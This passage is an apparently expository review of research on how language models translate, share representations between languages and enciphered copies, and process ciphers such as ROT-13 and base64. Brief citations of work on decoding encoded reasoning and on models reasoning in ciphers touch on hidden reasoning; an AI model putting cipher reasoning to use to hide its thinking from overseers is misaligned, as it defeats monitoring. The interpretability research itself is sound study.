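A model could fail to translate a word because it doesn't understand the word, or because it can't express the meaning in the target language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that the second problem accounts for much of the poor output in low-resource languages.

Researchers asked Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens to decode the most likely words from the intermediate layers. If any of these words had the right meaning in any language except the source, they counted the model as having understood the source word. For example, when a model was translating the Spanish word "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, an intermediate layer produced "chậm", Vietnamese for "slow".

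They then calculated how much of the failure came from the last step:

translation loss proportion = (words understood but translated wrongly) / (all words translated wrongly)

If a model gets 60 words wrong but understood 45 of them, the proportion is 75%. These are the averages across the target languages:

| Source language | Words understood, Aya 23 | Translation loss proportion, Aya 23 | Translation loss proportion, Llama 3.1 |
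|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

A low-resource language can cause a different problem depending on whether it is the input or the output. When models translated from Spanish or Hindi, most failures happened after the right meaning had appeared in an intermediate layer. This share was especially high for low-resource target languages, reaching 91% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. When the source was Telugu, Aya's main problem was understanding the input, and it often failed even when the target was a high-resource language such as French.

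A larger model seems to make fewer errors at the output stage. In a test with four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B identified the meaning of about as many words as the 8B version but translated more of them correctly. Output errors still accounted for a large share of its failures.

Bafna and colleagues also found that the two stages are not fully separate, because understanding depends partly on the target language. When Aya translated from Spanish, the share of words it understood was 33 percentage points lower with Amharic as the target than with English.

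The scoring probably exaggerates the output problem for some low-resource languages. Bafna and colleagues took the accepted translations from Google Translate, which gave an average of 9.5 words per concept in Spanish but only 1 in Amharic and 1.4 in Yoruba. A correct Amharic synonym could therefore be marked wrong, while an intermediate layer could succeed by matching any accepted word in any of 35 languages. The logit lens also can't show whether later layers used the word it detected. The study tested only single words, and writing a full sentence also requires grammar.

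### Training the two ends of the model

Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, tested the distinction between understanding and output by training only some of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers in each run. They taught the model Javanese and Sundanese with 52,000 machine-translated instructions and answers per language, then tested word translation between these languages and French, German, Russian and Chinese.

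For translation into Javanese, training the last ten layers was enough to reach high accuracy, while training the first ten produced no improvement. For translation from Javanese, training the first layers soon gave results close to those from training the whole model, while training the last layers hardly helped. Training only the last layers also gave poor results on tests of sentiment and general comprehension, which require the model to understand the language but not to write much of it.

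Training only the first four and last four layers worked almost as well as training all 32, but training eight layers in the middle left word translation about as poor as before. This suggests a model can learn much of a new language by connecting its words to representations it already has.

The results are causal evidence about where training helps, but they don't identify where the original model failed. Training late layers can compensate for problems that begin earlier, as Tamo and colleagues' experiment with Qwen also suggested. Salim and colleagues also trained the input vectors with the first layers and the output layer with the last ones, so some of the improvement may come from better vectors for Javanese and Sundanese tokens. Both languages are in the same family and use Latin script here. A language with an unfamiliar script, or one whose words are split into many tokens, might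 need changes to more of the early layers.

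## Can a model share representations between a language and its enciphered copy?

Natural languages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a model represents two of them similarly. They may share names and numerals, have a similar word order, or be used to write about the same things. An enciphered copy of a language shares no words with the original but is otherwise the same. Researchers rewrite English with new symbols and train a model from scratch on both versions. If the model learns a task in one version and can then do it in the other, the link must come from structure. Serbian's two scripts allow a similar comparison in natural text, but with an artificial copy researchers can also control how much of each version the model sees.

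Small models trained this way do share representations between the two versions, though not under all conditions.

### Why sharing is possible without common words

Suppose a corpus consists of ten two-word sentences and uses only four different words. ROT-13 gives the enciphered copy:

| English | Enciphered copy | Occurrences in each |
|---|---|---|
| dog barks | qbt onexf | 5 |
| dog sleeps | qbt fyrrcf | 3 |
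| cat sleeps | png fyrrcf | 2 |

Word frequency alone can't match the two vocabularies, because "barks" and "sleeps" both occur five times, so "onexf" could be either. The neighbouring words show which one it is. "Onexf" appears only with the most frequent word, just as "barks" does, while "fyrrcf" appears with two different words. Only one pairing of the four enciphered words with the four English ones gives the same counts.

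A model isn't told which English and enciphered words correspond, but learning the pairs can reduce the number of parameters it needs. After "dog", the next word is "barks" with probability 5/8 and "sleeps" with probability 3/8. The enciphered versions of those words have the same probabilities after "qbt", the enciphered form of "dog". The model could learn these probabilities twice, or it could give "dog" and "qbt" similar hidden states, learn the probabilities once, and use a separate direction to choose between English and enciphered output.

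The saving is trivial with four words but large with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. A table of every possible pair would have about 4.2 million entries, and a second table for the copy would double that. Linking each token to its counterpart in the copy takes only 2,048 links. Neural networks don't store such tables, but they do have a limited number of parameters. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* that models align languages because the representations of different languages have similar shapes, so aligning texts with similar meanings uses less capacity.

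Identical statistics make sharing possible but don't guarantee it. A model with enough parameters could predict both versions equally well while keeping them separate.

### Fake English

The first experiments used small versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Pires and colleagues had suspected that multilingual BERT depends on tokens that several languages share, which pull the rest of their vocabularies into a common space. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by removing the shared tokens.

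"Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT" (K et al., 2020) created "fake English" by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia. The result shared no characters with any other language. The model couldn't detect the shift in character numbers because it receives only an arbitrary number for each token.

K and colleagues trained models on two languages each. They then trained each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in only one of its languages (English or fake English), and tested it in the other. Guessing would score about 33%.

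| Language of the task examples | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.3% | 60.1% | 66.4% |
| Fake English | 70.9% | 59.6% | 65.7% |

Removing the common tokens lowered scores by at most 1.4 percentage points. On a second task, finding names, it made a statistically significant difference only in Russian, where the F1 score fell from 57.1 to 54.2.

Transfer between fake English and English was almost perfect. A model that had learned the sentence-judgement task only in fake English scored 78.0% in fake English and 77.5% in English.

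To find out which parts of the structure mattered, K and colleagues swapped tokens within sentences of both languages during the first stage of training. With the heaviest shuffling, accuracy after learning the task fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. They also tried replacing the Spanish, Hindi or Russian text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies. Accuracy was then between 34% and 36%, close to guessing, so word frequency was not enough, as in the four-word corpus. However, both changes also make the language harder to learn, so they may exaggerate how much transfer depends on similar word order or similar contexts.

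Even when transfer succeeded, the model had trouble comparing the two languages directly. When one sentence of a pair was in fake English and the other in Spanish, accuracy was only 58% to 61%, depending on which language came first, compared with 78.5% when both were in fake English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish. K and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to match words between the two sentences. If so, it could do this within each language even though the words weren't aligned well enough to match across languages.

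### What breaks the link?

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) made a simpler copy of English and tried to prevent their model from sharing representations between the two. To make the copy, they split an easy-to-read English New Testament into tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and added 2,048 to each token's number. The model had fewer than a million parameters and took under 40 minutes to train, so they could test many versions.

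They measured alignment at the input (layer 0) and at layer 8, using nearest neighbours:

multilinguality = (W₀ + W₈ + S₀ + S₈) / 4

W is the share of words whose nearest neighbour in the other version is the correct counterpart, and S is the same share for sentences. A score of 1 would mean that the nearest neighbour of every word and sentence was its counterpart at both layers.

Dufter and Schütze suspected that three features of BERT tie the two versions together even without common words:

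- **Position vectors.** BERT adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and both versions normally use the same ones.
- **Special tokens.** Both versions normally use the same markers for things like the start of a text or a hidden word.
- **Random replacement.** During training, BERT replaces some words with random tokens from the whole vocabulary, so enciphered words sometimes appear in English sentences.

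They removed these links separately and together, and also changed the model's size and the training text:

| Change | Multilinguality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random replacement | 0.68 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.12 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Much larger model and all three | 0.00 |
| A different half of the text for each version | 0.25 |
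| Reversed word order in the copy | 0.01 |

Removing the three links hardly affected how well the small model predicted its training text. The same architecture can therefore learn both versions about equally well with or without aligning them, so measuring only its predictions would not show whether they were aligned.

The most surprising result came from reversing the word order. In the four-word corpus, "dog barks" would become "onexf qbt", and a codebreaker could still use the counts to match every word. The model, however, failed to match the vocabularies. Dufter and Schütze think the positions are the obstacle, because the first English word corresponds to the last enciphered one, whose position changes with the length of the sentence. They suggest that encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions might help.

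The effect was similar in natural languages. Dufter and Schütze trained a larger model on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi, then taught it the sentence-judgement task in English. Reversing the German training text lowered accuracy in German from 57% to 41% and left accuracy in Hindi almost unchanged. Removing the three links lowered accuracy to 37% in German and 38% in Hindi.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Dufter and Schütze's larger model scored lower, which they interpret as a sign that models share representations when they are short of parameters. But K and colleagues found that more parameters helped. In their 12-layer models, the gap between accuracy in fake English and in Russian shrank from 18.9 points with 4 million parameters to 13.3 points with 133 million. Adding layers while holding the total number of parameters nearly constant also narrowed the gap, from 21.6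 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24.

The amount of training text may explain the disagreement. Dufter and Schütze used 228,000 words, few enough for a large model to nearly memorise, while K and colleagues used up to a gigabyte per language. But a shortage of parameters can't be the whole explanation, because Dufter and Schütze's larger model developed most of its alignment late in training, after it had begun to overfit.

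### Models trained separately

A model could share representations between languages because of the languages' structure or because it was trained on them together. Wu and colleagues tested these explanations in eight-layer BERT models. When they gave each language its own input vectors and first three layers, average accuracy on sentence judgement fell by 7.8 points. With six separate layers, accuracy in Russian and Chinese fell to about the level of guessing. A model trained on both languages therefore needs some shared layers for transfer, but not shared tokens.

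They also trained a separate model for each language and found that one model's hidden states could be rotated to line up with another's. Suppose an English model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), and a French model represents "chien" (dog) as (0, 1) and "chat" (cat) as (−1, 0). Cosine similarity would match "cat" with "chien". But a quarter turn moves both English vectors exactly onto the correct French ones. To find the best rotation W for real models, Wu and colleagues took matching words or sentences, with hidden states X in one model and Y in the other, and minimised the size of:

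WX − Y

With only 10,000 parallel sentences to learn the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other model was often the correct translation.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, extended this to models that predict the next token, as current language models do. They compared models that were each trained on one of nine languages, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of sentences, and rotating either model's hidden states doesn't change it. Across all 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

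Similar languages had more similar arrangements, scoring 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. The arrangements also became more similar as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. In the middle layer, English had a CKA of 0.82 with Swahili and 0.81 with Amharic. The Swahili and Amharic models had about as much training text as the English one, so the results show that these languages can be aligned with English, but not that models align them when text is scarce.

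Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the rotation carries usable information. They took a hidden state from the English model on a question about a capital city, rotated it and patched it into the German model. In most cases, the German model's prediction moved to the English model's answer. One of their measures is more lenient, since it counts any increase in the probability of that answer as a success. Still, because the German model could use the transplanted state, the test supports the view that both models use common representations to produce their answers, even though they never shared a parameter.

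A single model trained on English and its enciphered copy has an easier task, since the two versions have exactly the same structure.

### How an unequal split affects sharing

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) studied how the dominance of one language in the training text affects whether a model shares representations between languages. They created two "cloned languages" by duplicating the vocabulary of a model similar to GPT-2, which had 85 million parameters excluding its token vectors. They randomly assigned each passage from a collection of English books to one clone, so the model never saw the same passage in both.

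They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and used it to calculate:

token efficiency = (tokens a single-language model would need for the same perplexity) / (tokens the model saw in that language)

A value above 1 means that training on the other clone helped. A value below 1 means that it did harm. The total was always 1.2 billion tokens:

| Split | Perplexity, first clone | Perplexity, second clone | Token efficiency, second clone |
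|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 21.9 | – | – |
| 50% / 50% | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| 90% / 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |

With an even split, the model did worse than two separate models that were each trained on half the data and had a perplexity of 25.3. With a 90/10 split, the model was trained on only about 120 million tokens of the rarer clone but predicted it as well as a single-language model trained on 250 million.

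The internal measurements changed in the same direction. Schäfer and colleagues compared the hidden states for matching tokens. They also compared gradients, the changes to the weights that training would make after each version of a passage. Here are the cosine similarities:

| | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 4 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Hidden states, layer 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
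| Gradients | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The gradient similarity of 0.53 is more informative than the similarity between hidden states, because it means a training step that improves predictions in one clone tends to improve them in the other. The evenly trained model had a similarity of 0.88 between hidden states in layer 4 but gained nothing from having two clones, which again shows that similar hidden states are weak evidence of shared processing.

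A possible explanation, which the experiments didn't test directly, is that the model first develops useful representations for the dominant language. The easiest way to improve on the rare clone is then to connect its tokens to those representations. When the model learns both clones at the same pace, it may build two separate sets.

The advantage of an uneven split was greater with more clones. In a model with ten, one dominant clone got half the tokens and the nine rare clones got about 67 million each. The rare clones still had a lower perplexity than when all ten got 120 million each (33.4 against about 35.6). The advantage also grew with scale. When Schäfer and colleagues trained for 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 split gave better results than the even split in both clones, and a model with about 300 million parameters showed the same pattern.

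They could also use the effect while keeping the overall balance even. In a longer run of 3.6 billion tokens, they trained on a 90/10 split for the first half and reversed it for the second. The final perplexities were 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both clones under a constant even split. Training only on one clone and then only on the other failed badly because the model forgot the first.

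### From clones to low-resource languages

If these results applied fully to natural languages, a language with little text would get more out of every token because English dominates the mixture. Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French to check. The effect was much weaker:

| Language with 10% of the tokens | Separate vocabularies | Common tokens merged |
|---|---|---|
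| Second clone of English | 2.08 | – |
| French | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| English | 1.10 | 1.33 |

These values are token efficiencies. For French, the benefit disappeared with longer training, although it increased in a larger model. The unequal split also didn't make the hidden states or gradients for English and French clearly more similar. The rarer language still benefits in some conditions, but the experiment isn't good evidence that an unequal split makes the model share more representations between real languages.

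The clones are something like an upper limit for low-resource languages. They show that a rare language can share representations with English when the two have the same structure. However, in the 1.2-billion-token runs with the 85-million-parameter model, the clone with 10% of the tokens had a higher perplexity than one with 50%. Its perplexity became the lower of the two only with longer training or a larger model. French is also much closer to English than Yoruba or Jinghpaw are, and low-resource languages usually make up far less than 10% of the tokens.

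The results are also limited as evidence about ciphers. A model with cloned languages is trained on millions of enciphered tokens, each corresponding to exactly one English token. With ROT-13, an ordinary tokeniser may keep "Tower" whole but split "Gbjre" into pieces, so the two versions have different token statistics. However, *Wine is Not v i n* (2021) reports that BERT still produced compatible representations for English and fake English when one had longer tokens than the other, although it did best when the lengths matched.

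The amount of training text is a bigger obstacle. Every model in these experiments was trained on the enciphered text for many steps. Most deployed models have been trained on little enciphered text, and when a cipher appears only in the prompt, the weights don't change.

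## How do models process base64, ROT-13 and other familiar encodings?

People post ROT-13 and base64 on web pages, so most models have had some training on both. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn base64 because it helps them predict the many pages that contain it. A model could either apply the encoding's rule to each character in turn, or recognise common encoded strings as it recognises foreign words, linking the ROT-13 string "gur" to "the" without converting each letter.

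Applying the rule and recognising encoded strings should lead to different errors. A model that applies the rule should decode rare words as well as common ones, and a shift of 12 letters about as well as a shift of 13. A model that recognises strings should do well only on strings that were frequent in its training text.

### Encoding a word by hand

ROT-13 turns "dog" into "qbt" and "dug" into "qht", so changing one letter of the word changes one letter of the cipher.

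Base64 works on the bits that a computer uses to store the letters:

1. Write the 8-bit code for each letter: 01100100 for "d", 01101111 for "o" and 01100111 for "g".
2. Join the codes and cut them into groups of six bits: 011001, 000110, 111101, 100111.
3. Read each group as a number: 25, 6, 61, 39.
4. Look up each number in the list A–Z, a–z, 0–9, +, /, counting from zero: Z, G, 9, n.

Base64 encodes "dog" as "ZG9n", in which no single character stands for "o". The "G" combines the last two bits of "d" with the first four of "o", and the "9" combines the rest of "o" with the first two bits of "g". Changing the "o" to "u" therefore changes both characters, and "dug" becomes "ZHVn".

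The encoded form also depends on where the word falls in the text:

| Characters before "dog" | Base64 characters that depend only on "dog" |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, … | ZG9n |
| 1, 4, 7, … | RvZ |
| 2, 5, 8, … | kb2 |

To recognise words in base64, a model would therefore need to learn three versions of each word, compared with only one in ROT-13. In two of the base64 versions, the characters at the edges of the word also change with the neighbouring letters.

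Tokenisation adds another difficulty. The small tokeniser described earlier, whose only merged tokens were "do", "dog" and "dot", would keep "dog" whole but split "qbt" into three tokens and "ZG9n" into four. Real tokenisers also have longer tokens for frequent base64 strings, such as "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. But token boundaries need not match the boundaries between encoded letters.

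*Base64Bench*, a benchmark for encoding and decoding base64, says the task is complex for a model that works with tokens, partly because of the overlap between characters, but reports impressive results. A correct answer doesn't show which of the two ways a model used, so researchers have to look at the model's internal features or its pattern of errors.

### Base64 features in a one-layer model

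The best-known internal evidence comes from an early sparse autoencoder study at Anthropic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer. They trained several sparse autoencoders on it, each with a different number of features. With 512 features, one was specific to base64 and seemed to be active on every base64 token. With 4,096 features, there were three:

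- One was active mainly on letters within base64 strings.
- One was active mainly on digits within them.
- One was active on base64 that encodes ordinary text, and particularly on "ICAgICAg".

With 16,384 features, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They think a small autoencoder merges similar features into one broad feature, and a larger autoencoder can separate them.

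The split between letters and digits probably comes from the tokeniser. It always joins two neighbouring digits, so "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp". If a token is a single digit, the next token therefore can't begin with a digit. Accordingly, the digit feature predicted mostly the same tokens as the letter feature but gave digits a much lower score.

The third feature is more surprising, because it separates encoded text from other encoded data. Its strongest examples contained passages that decode to readable characters, while those for the other two features did not. But a model can make this distinction without decoding anything, because it could learn to detect patterns in the encoded text from frequency alone. For example, the codes for lower-case English letters all begin with 011, so when such a letter starts a group of four base64 characters, the group can begin only with Y,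 Z or a letter from a to e.

Bricken and colleagues also examined features for Arabic and Hebrew script in the same model:

| | Arabic | Hebrew | Base64 (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a statistical test for the script or encoding | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with the closest feature in a second model | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Other inputs that activate the most similar neuron | Other non-English languages | Other non-English languages | Code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |

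The second model had the same design and training text but a different random start, so the high correlations in the middle row suggest that the features did not arise by chance in one training run. The low value for base64 in the first row is partly due to the test, which also counted hexadecimal strings, for which the model had a separate feature. Base64 is also harder than Arabic script to identify from a single token. An Arabic letter rarely appears outside text in Arabic script, but "fr" could be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French.

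Like base64, Arabic and Hebrew were spread over several features, some of which depended on how the tokeniser split the text. For example, one Arabic feature was active on the first token of a split character and another on the last. The same neuron was most similar to both the Arabic and Hebrew features, while the neuron most similar to the base64 feature was a different one that also responded to code. This hints that the model groups base64 with code rather than with languages, but the features correlated only weakly with these neurons (0.1 for Hebrew and 0.18 for base64).

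The features also affect the output. Bricken and colleagues found that removing them made the matching tokens less likely, and forcing them to be active made the model produce matching text. This shows that the model recognises base64 as a kind of text and continues it plausibly, but not that it can recover the encoded words, which a single layer would probably struggle to do.

Models with more layers can do more with an encoded word after recognising the encoding. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, found that English words are readable in a larger model's intermediate layers while it writes ROT-13. By contrast, *ALICE* (2025) describes a 12-layer model built only to solve substitution ciphers, in which any letter can replace any other. There are so many possible ciphers that the test ciphers almost certainly did not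 appear in training, so the model could not have memorised the enciphered words. The researchers decoded the activations after each layer and found that the structure of whole words formed mainly in the later layers.

### Common and rare shifts

Shift ciphers are a good test of whether general models apply a rule, because the rule is the same for all 25 possible shifts but some shifts are far more common online than others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The most common were 13 (ROT-13), which online forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, the simplest example. ROT-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

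They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site at every shift. The prompt named the shift and gave an example, but did not ask for intermediate steps. These are the shares of sentences the models decoded without any error:

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | 51% |
| Any other | 0% | Under 3% |

Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. Poor spelling is also an unlikely cause, since both models could spell more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words. Frequency explains most of the pattern, but not why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4.

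Applying ROT-13 twice gives back the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. A model that applied the rule should do both equally well, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%.

### Why probable text is easier to decode

One difference between the two tasks is that decoding produces English and encoding produces strings that look random. McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of probable output directly with three sets of sentences:

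| Probability of the plain text | Example | GPT-4 accuracy, ROT-13 |
|---|---|---|
| High | "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" | 51% |
| Medium | "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" | Not compared here |
| Low | "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" | 13% |

They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(plain text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | plain text) · P(plain text)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every plain text except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. If the model's decoding of the cipher is uncertain, several plain texts remain possible and the model will favour the more common ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should follow the pattern of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

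In one test, they changed the end of the first sentence above to "of their owl". The last word is then "bjy" in ROT-13, whereas "own" would be "bja". Here is how the formula works with invented numbers:

| Candidate | P("bjy" given the candidate) | P(candidate) after "of their" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| own | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

"Own" comes out about 100 times as likely as "owl", although the letters fit "owl" better. GPT-4 did answer "own". Across all the sentences altered in this way, both models gave the more usual word more often than the correct one.

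With rare shifts, the output was sometimes almost unrelated to the input. At a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 68 single-character edits, compared with 3 for ROT-13. Some of the shift-10 answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". At a shift of 2, words from the instructions appeared in the answers, such as "decryption" in place of "decision". Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that a model has decoded the text.

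### Writing out each letter

Models do much better when they write intermediate steps before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy studied this method in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. To control for token fragmentation, they used only seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into two tokens. These ranged from common words, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

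When GPT-4 answered directly, its accuracy was zero for most shifts. When prompted with a demonstration of decoding one letter at a time (for "fgnl", f → s, g → t, n → a, l → y, giving "stay"), its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

The errors followed the size of the shift. A model can decode a shift of n by moving n places back or 26 − n places forward, so the shorter route has min(n, 26 − n) steps. If each step fails independently with probability e, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word is:

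(1 − e)^(7 · min(n, 26 − n))

With an error rate of 1% per step, this formula predicts an accuracy of 93% for a shift of 1, 43% for 12, 40% for 13 and 93% for 25. As predicted, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. At large shifts, it also sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. Prabhakar and colleagues call this noisy reasoning. The formula also predicts the lowest accuracy at 13, but GPT-4's accuracy rose sharply there, which they attribute to memorisation.

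They also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer, for 100 strings of each kind:

| | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13, common words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Shift of 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| Shift of 4, common words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Shift of 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

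With ROT-13 and common words, most correct answers came after at least one wrong letter in the written steps. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that has written S, T, A, Z can correct it to "stay". Such guessing helps with common words at any shift but not with nonsense strings. GPT-4 recovered only one nonsense string after a wrong letter at a shift of 4, but 19 at a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for ROT-13 the model has two paths to the answer, one through the written steps and one directly from the input.

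The direct path probably relies on more than memory for whole words, because strings like "xcbrouw" would hardly ever appear in ROT-13 online. GPT-4 may have memorised which letter, or short group of letters, replaces which. This would fall between applying a general rule and recognising words, since a table of 26 letters works on any string but only for one shift.

For rarer shifts, models seem to need the written steps. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each, accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar example from the later GPT-4o, which solved one cipher after listing the letter mappings but failed an encoding task when it answered without them. A model that decodes a rare shift by writing out the steps applies the rule partly through its own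 output, so its hidden states for the enciphered text may not encode the whole plain word until it has written the letters.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* Its accuracy on shift ciphers was much higher than GPT-4's but still depended on how probable the plain text was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

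The effect of frequency was smaller. o1 decoded probable sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but it decoded less probable ones better with a shift of 13. It also used far more reasoning tokens for a shift of 12, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. One cipher can therefore be harder for a model than another even if its accuracy on both is similar.

These models are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can decode. But Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models' skill at reasoning in a cipher still correlates with how common the cipher is in training data.

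## Do ciphers share representations with low-resource languages?

ROT-13 and Somali are both rare in the training text of a model trained mostly on English. Neither looks like English, and tokenizers tend to split both into many short tokens. Such a model might therefore represent ciphers and low-resource languages in similar ways.

*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, reports the most direct test. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards ROT-13, the model answered some questions in languages such as Welsh, Somali and Lithuanian. They suggest that ciphers and these languages share structure inside the model, but simpler explanations could also account for the result. Nobody appears to have published a replication as of October 2026.

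### How well can the models write ciphers?

Gross and colleagues used 15 common English words: animal, beautiful, brother, chair, computer, drink, fruit, happy, horse, machine, money, sister, speak, table and water. They gave the models two tasks:

- **Translation:** the prompt gives one of the words and asks for it in a named cipher, after three solved examples.
- **Reverse dictionary:** the prompt gives a short definition, and the model has to find the word and write it in the cipher, after two solved examples.

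With ten ciphers, this made 30 prompts per cipher and 300 in total. (Morse code, binary and base64 are encodings, but the paper counts them as ciphers.) The researchers told the models not to reason before answering, and they accepted only exact matches. The table shows how "water" looks in each cipher and how many of the 30 answers were correct:

| Cipher | "water" | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
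|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak (look-alike digits) | w4t3r | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | aterway | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Rail fence (letters in a zigzag over two rows) | wtrae | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Base64 | d2F0ZXI= | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Caesar (shift of 3) | zdwhu | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| ROT-13 | jngre | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | dzgvi | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère (shifts set by the keyword "key") | gerov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
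| Morse code | .-- .- - . .-. | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 01110111 01100001 … | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |

GPT-5 got 299 of the 300 answers right, Qwen 66, Gemma 53 and Llama 20. Llama and Gemma were often wrong by only one or two characters, so a model could score zero on a cipher and still have learned something about it. But Llama never wrote a word correctly in ROT-13, the main cipher in the experiments on overlap with languages.

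### From the English word to the cipher

Gross and colleagues next applied the logit lens to prompts that the three open models had answered correctly. When the models translated from English into a cipher, the readings usually went through three stages. For "water" in Leetspeak, Llama's 32 layers showed:

1. **Layers 22 to 24:** the English word "water".
2. **From layer 28:** pieces of the word, such as "wat" and then "wa".
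3. **Layers 31 and 32:** the characters of the answer, starting with "w".

For the next character, the lens showed the piece "ate" before the model correctly wrote "4". Qwen followed a similar sequence in a reverse-dictionary prompt for "table". The English word became readable at layer 32 of 36, and the model split and converted it in the last few layers. In the other direction, from a cipher into English, the whole word appeared as a single token instead of letter by letter.

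Gemma was an exception for base64. Neither the English word nor its pieces appeared before the first two base64 characters. Gemma may have memorised the base64 forms of common words, or it may have converted them in a way the logit lens can't detect.

Gross and colleagues compare this sequence with the English words that appear in the middle layers when models write other languages. The comparison supports the idea that models leave both kinds of conversion until late, but less strongly than it seems to, because a model enciphering "water" needs the English spelling to apply the cipher, while a model writing Chinese doesn't need the English word for "flower". In the translation task, the English word is also in the prompt. The reverse-dictionary task avoids this second problem, although the paper in one place describes that task as translation from a cipher into English.

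The logit-lens results also can't explain how Llama processes ROT-13, since Llama gave no correct ROT-13 answers to examine. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) provides some independent evidence that models can decode enciphered input internally. It compared reversible substitutions with ones that lose information, and the six models tested did slightly but consistently better with the reversible ones across four datasets. The study did not test whether models process ciphers the way they process low-resource languages.

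### Steering Llama towards ROT-13

To build a steering vector for ROT-13, Gross and colleagues paired enciphered text with the English original, such as "Nofbyhgryl! V'q or qryvtugrq" with "Absolutely! I'd be delighted". They added the vector at layers 7 to 14, at strengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and gave the model 110 prompts:

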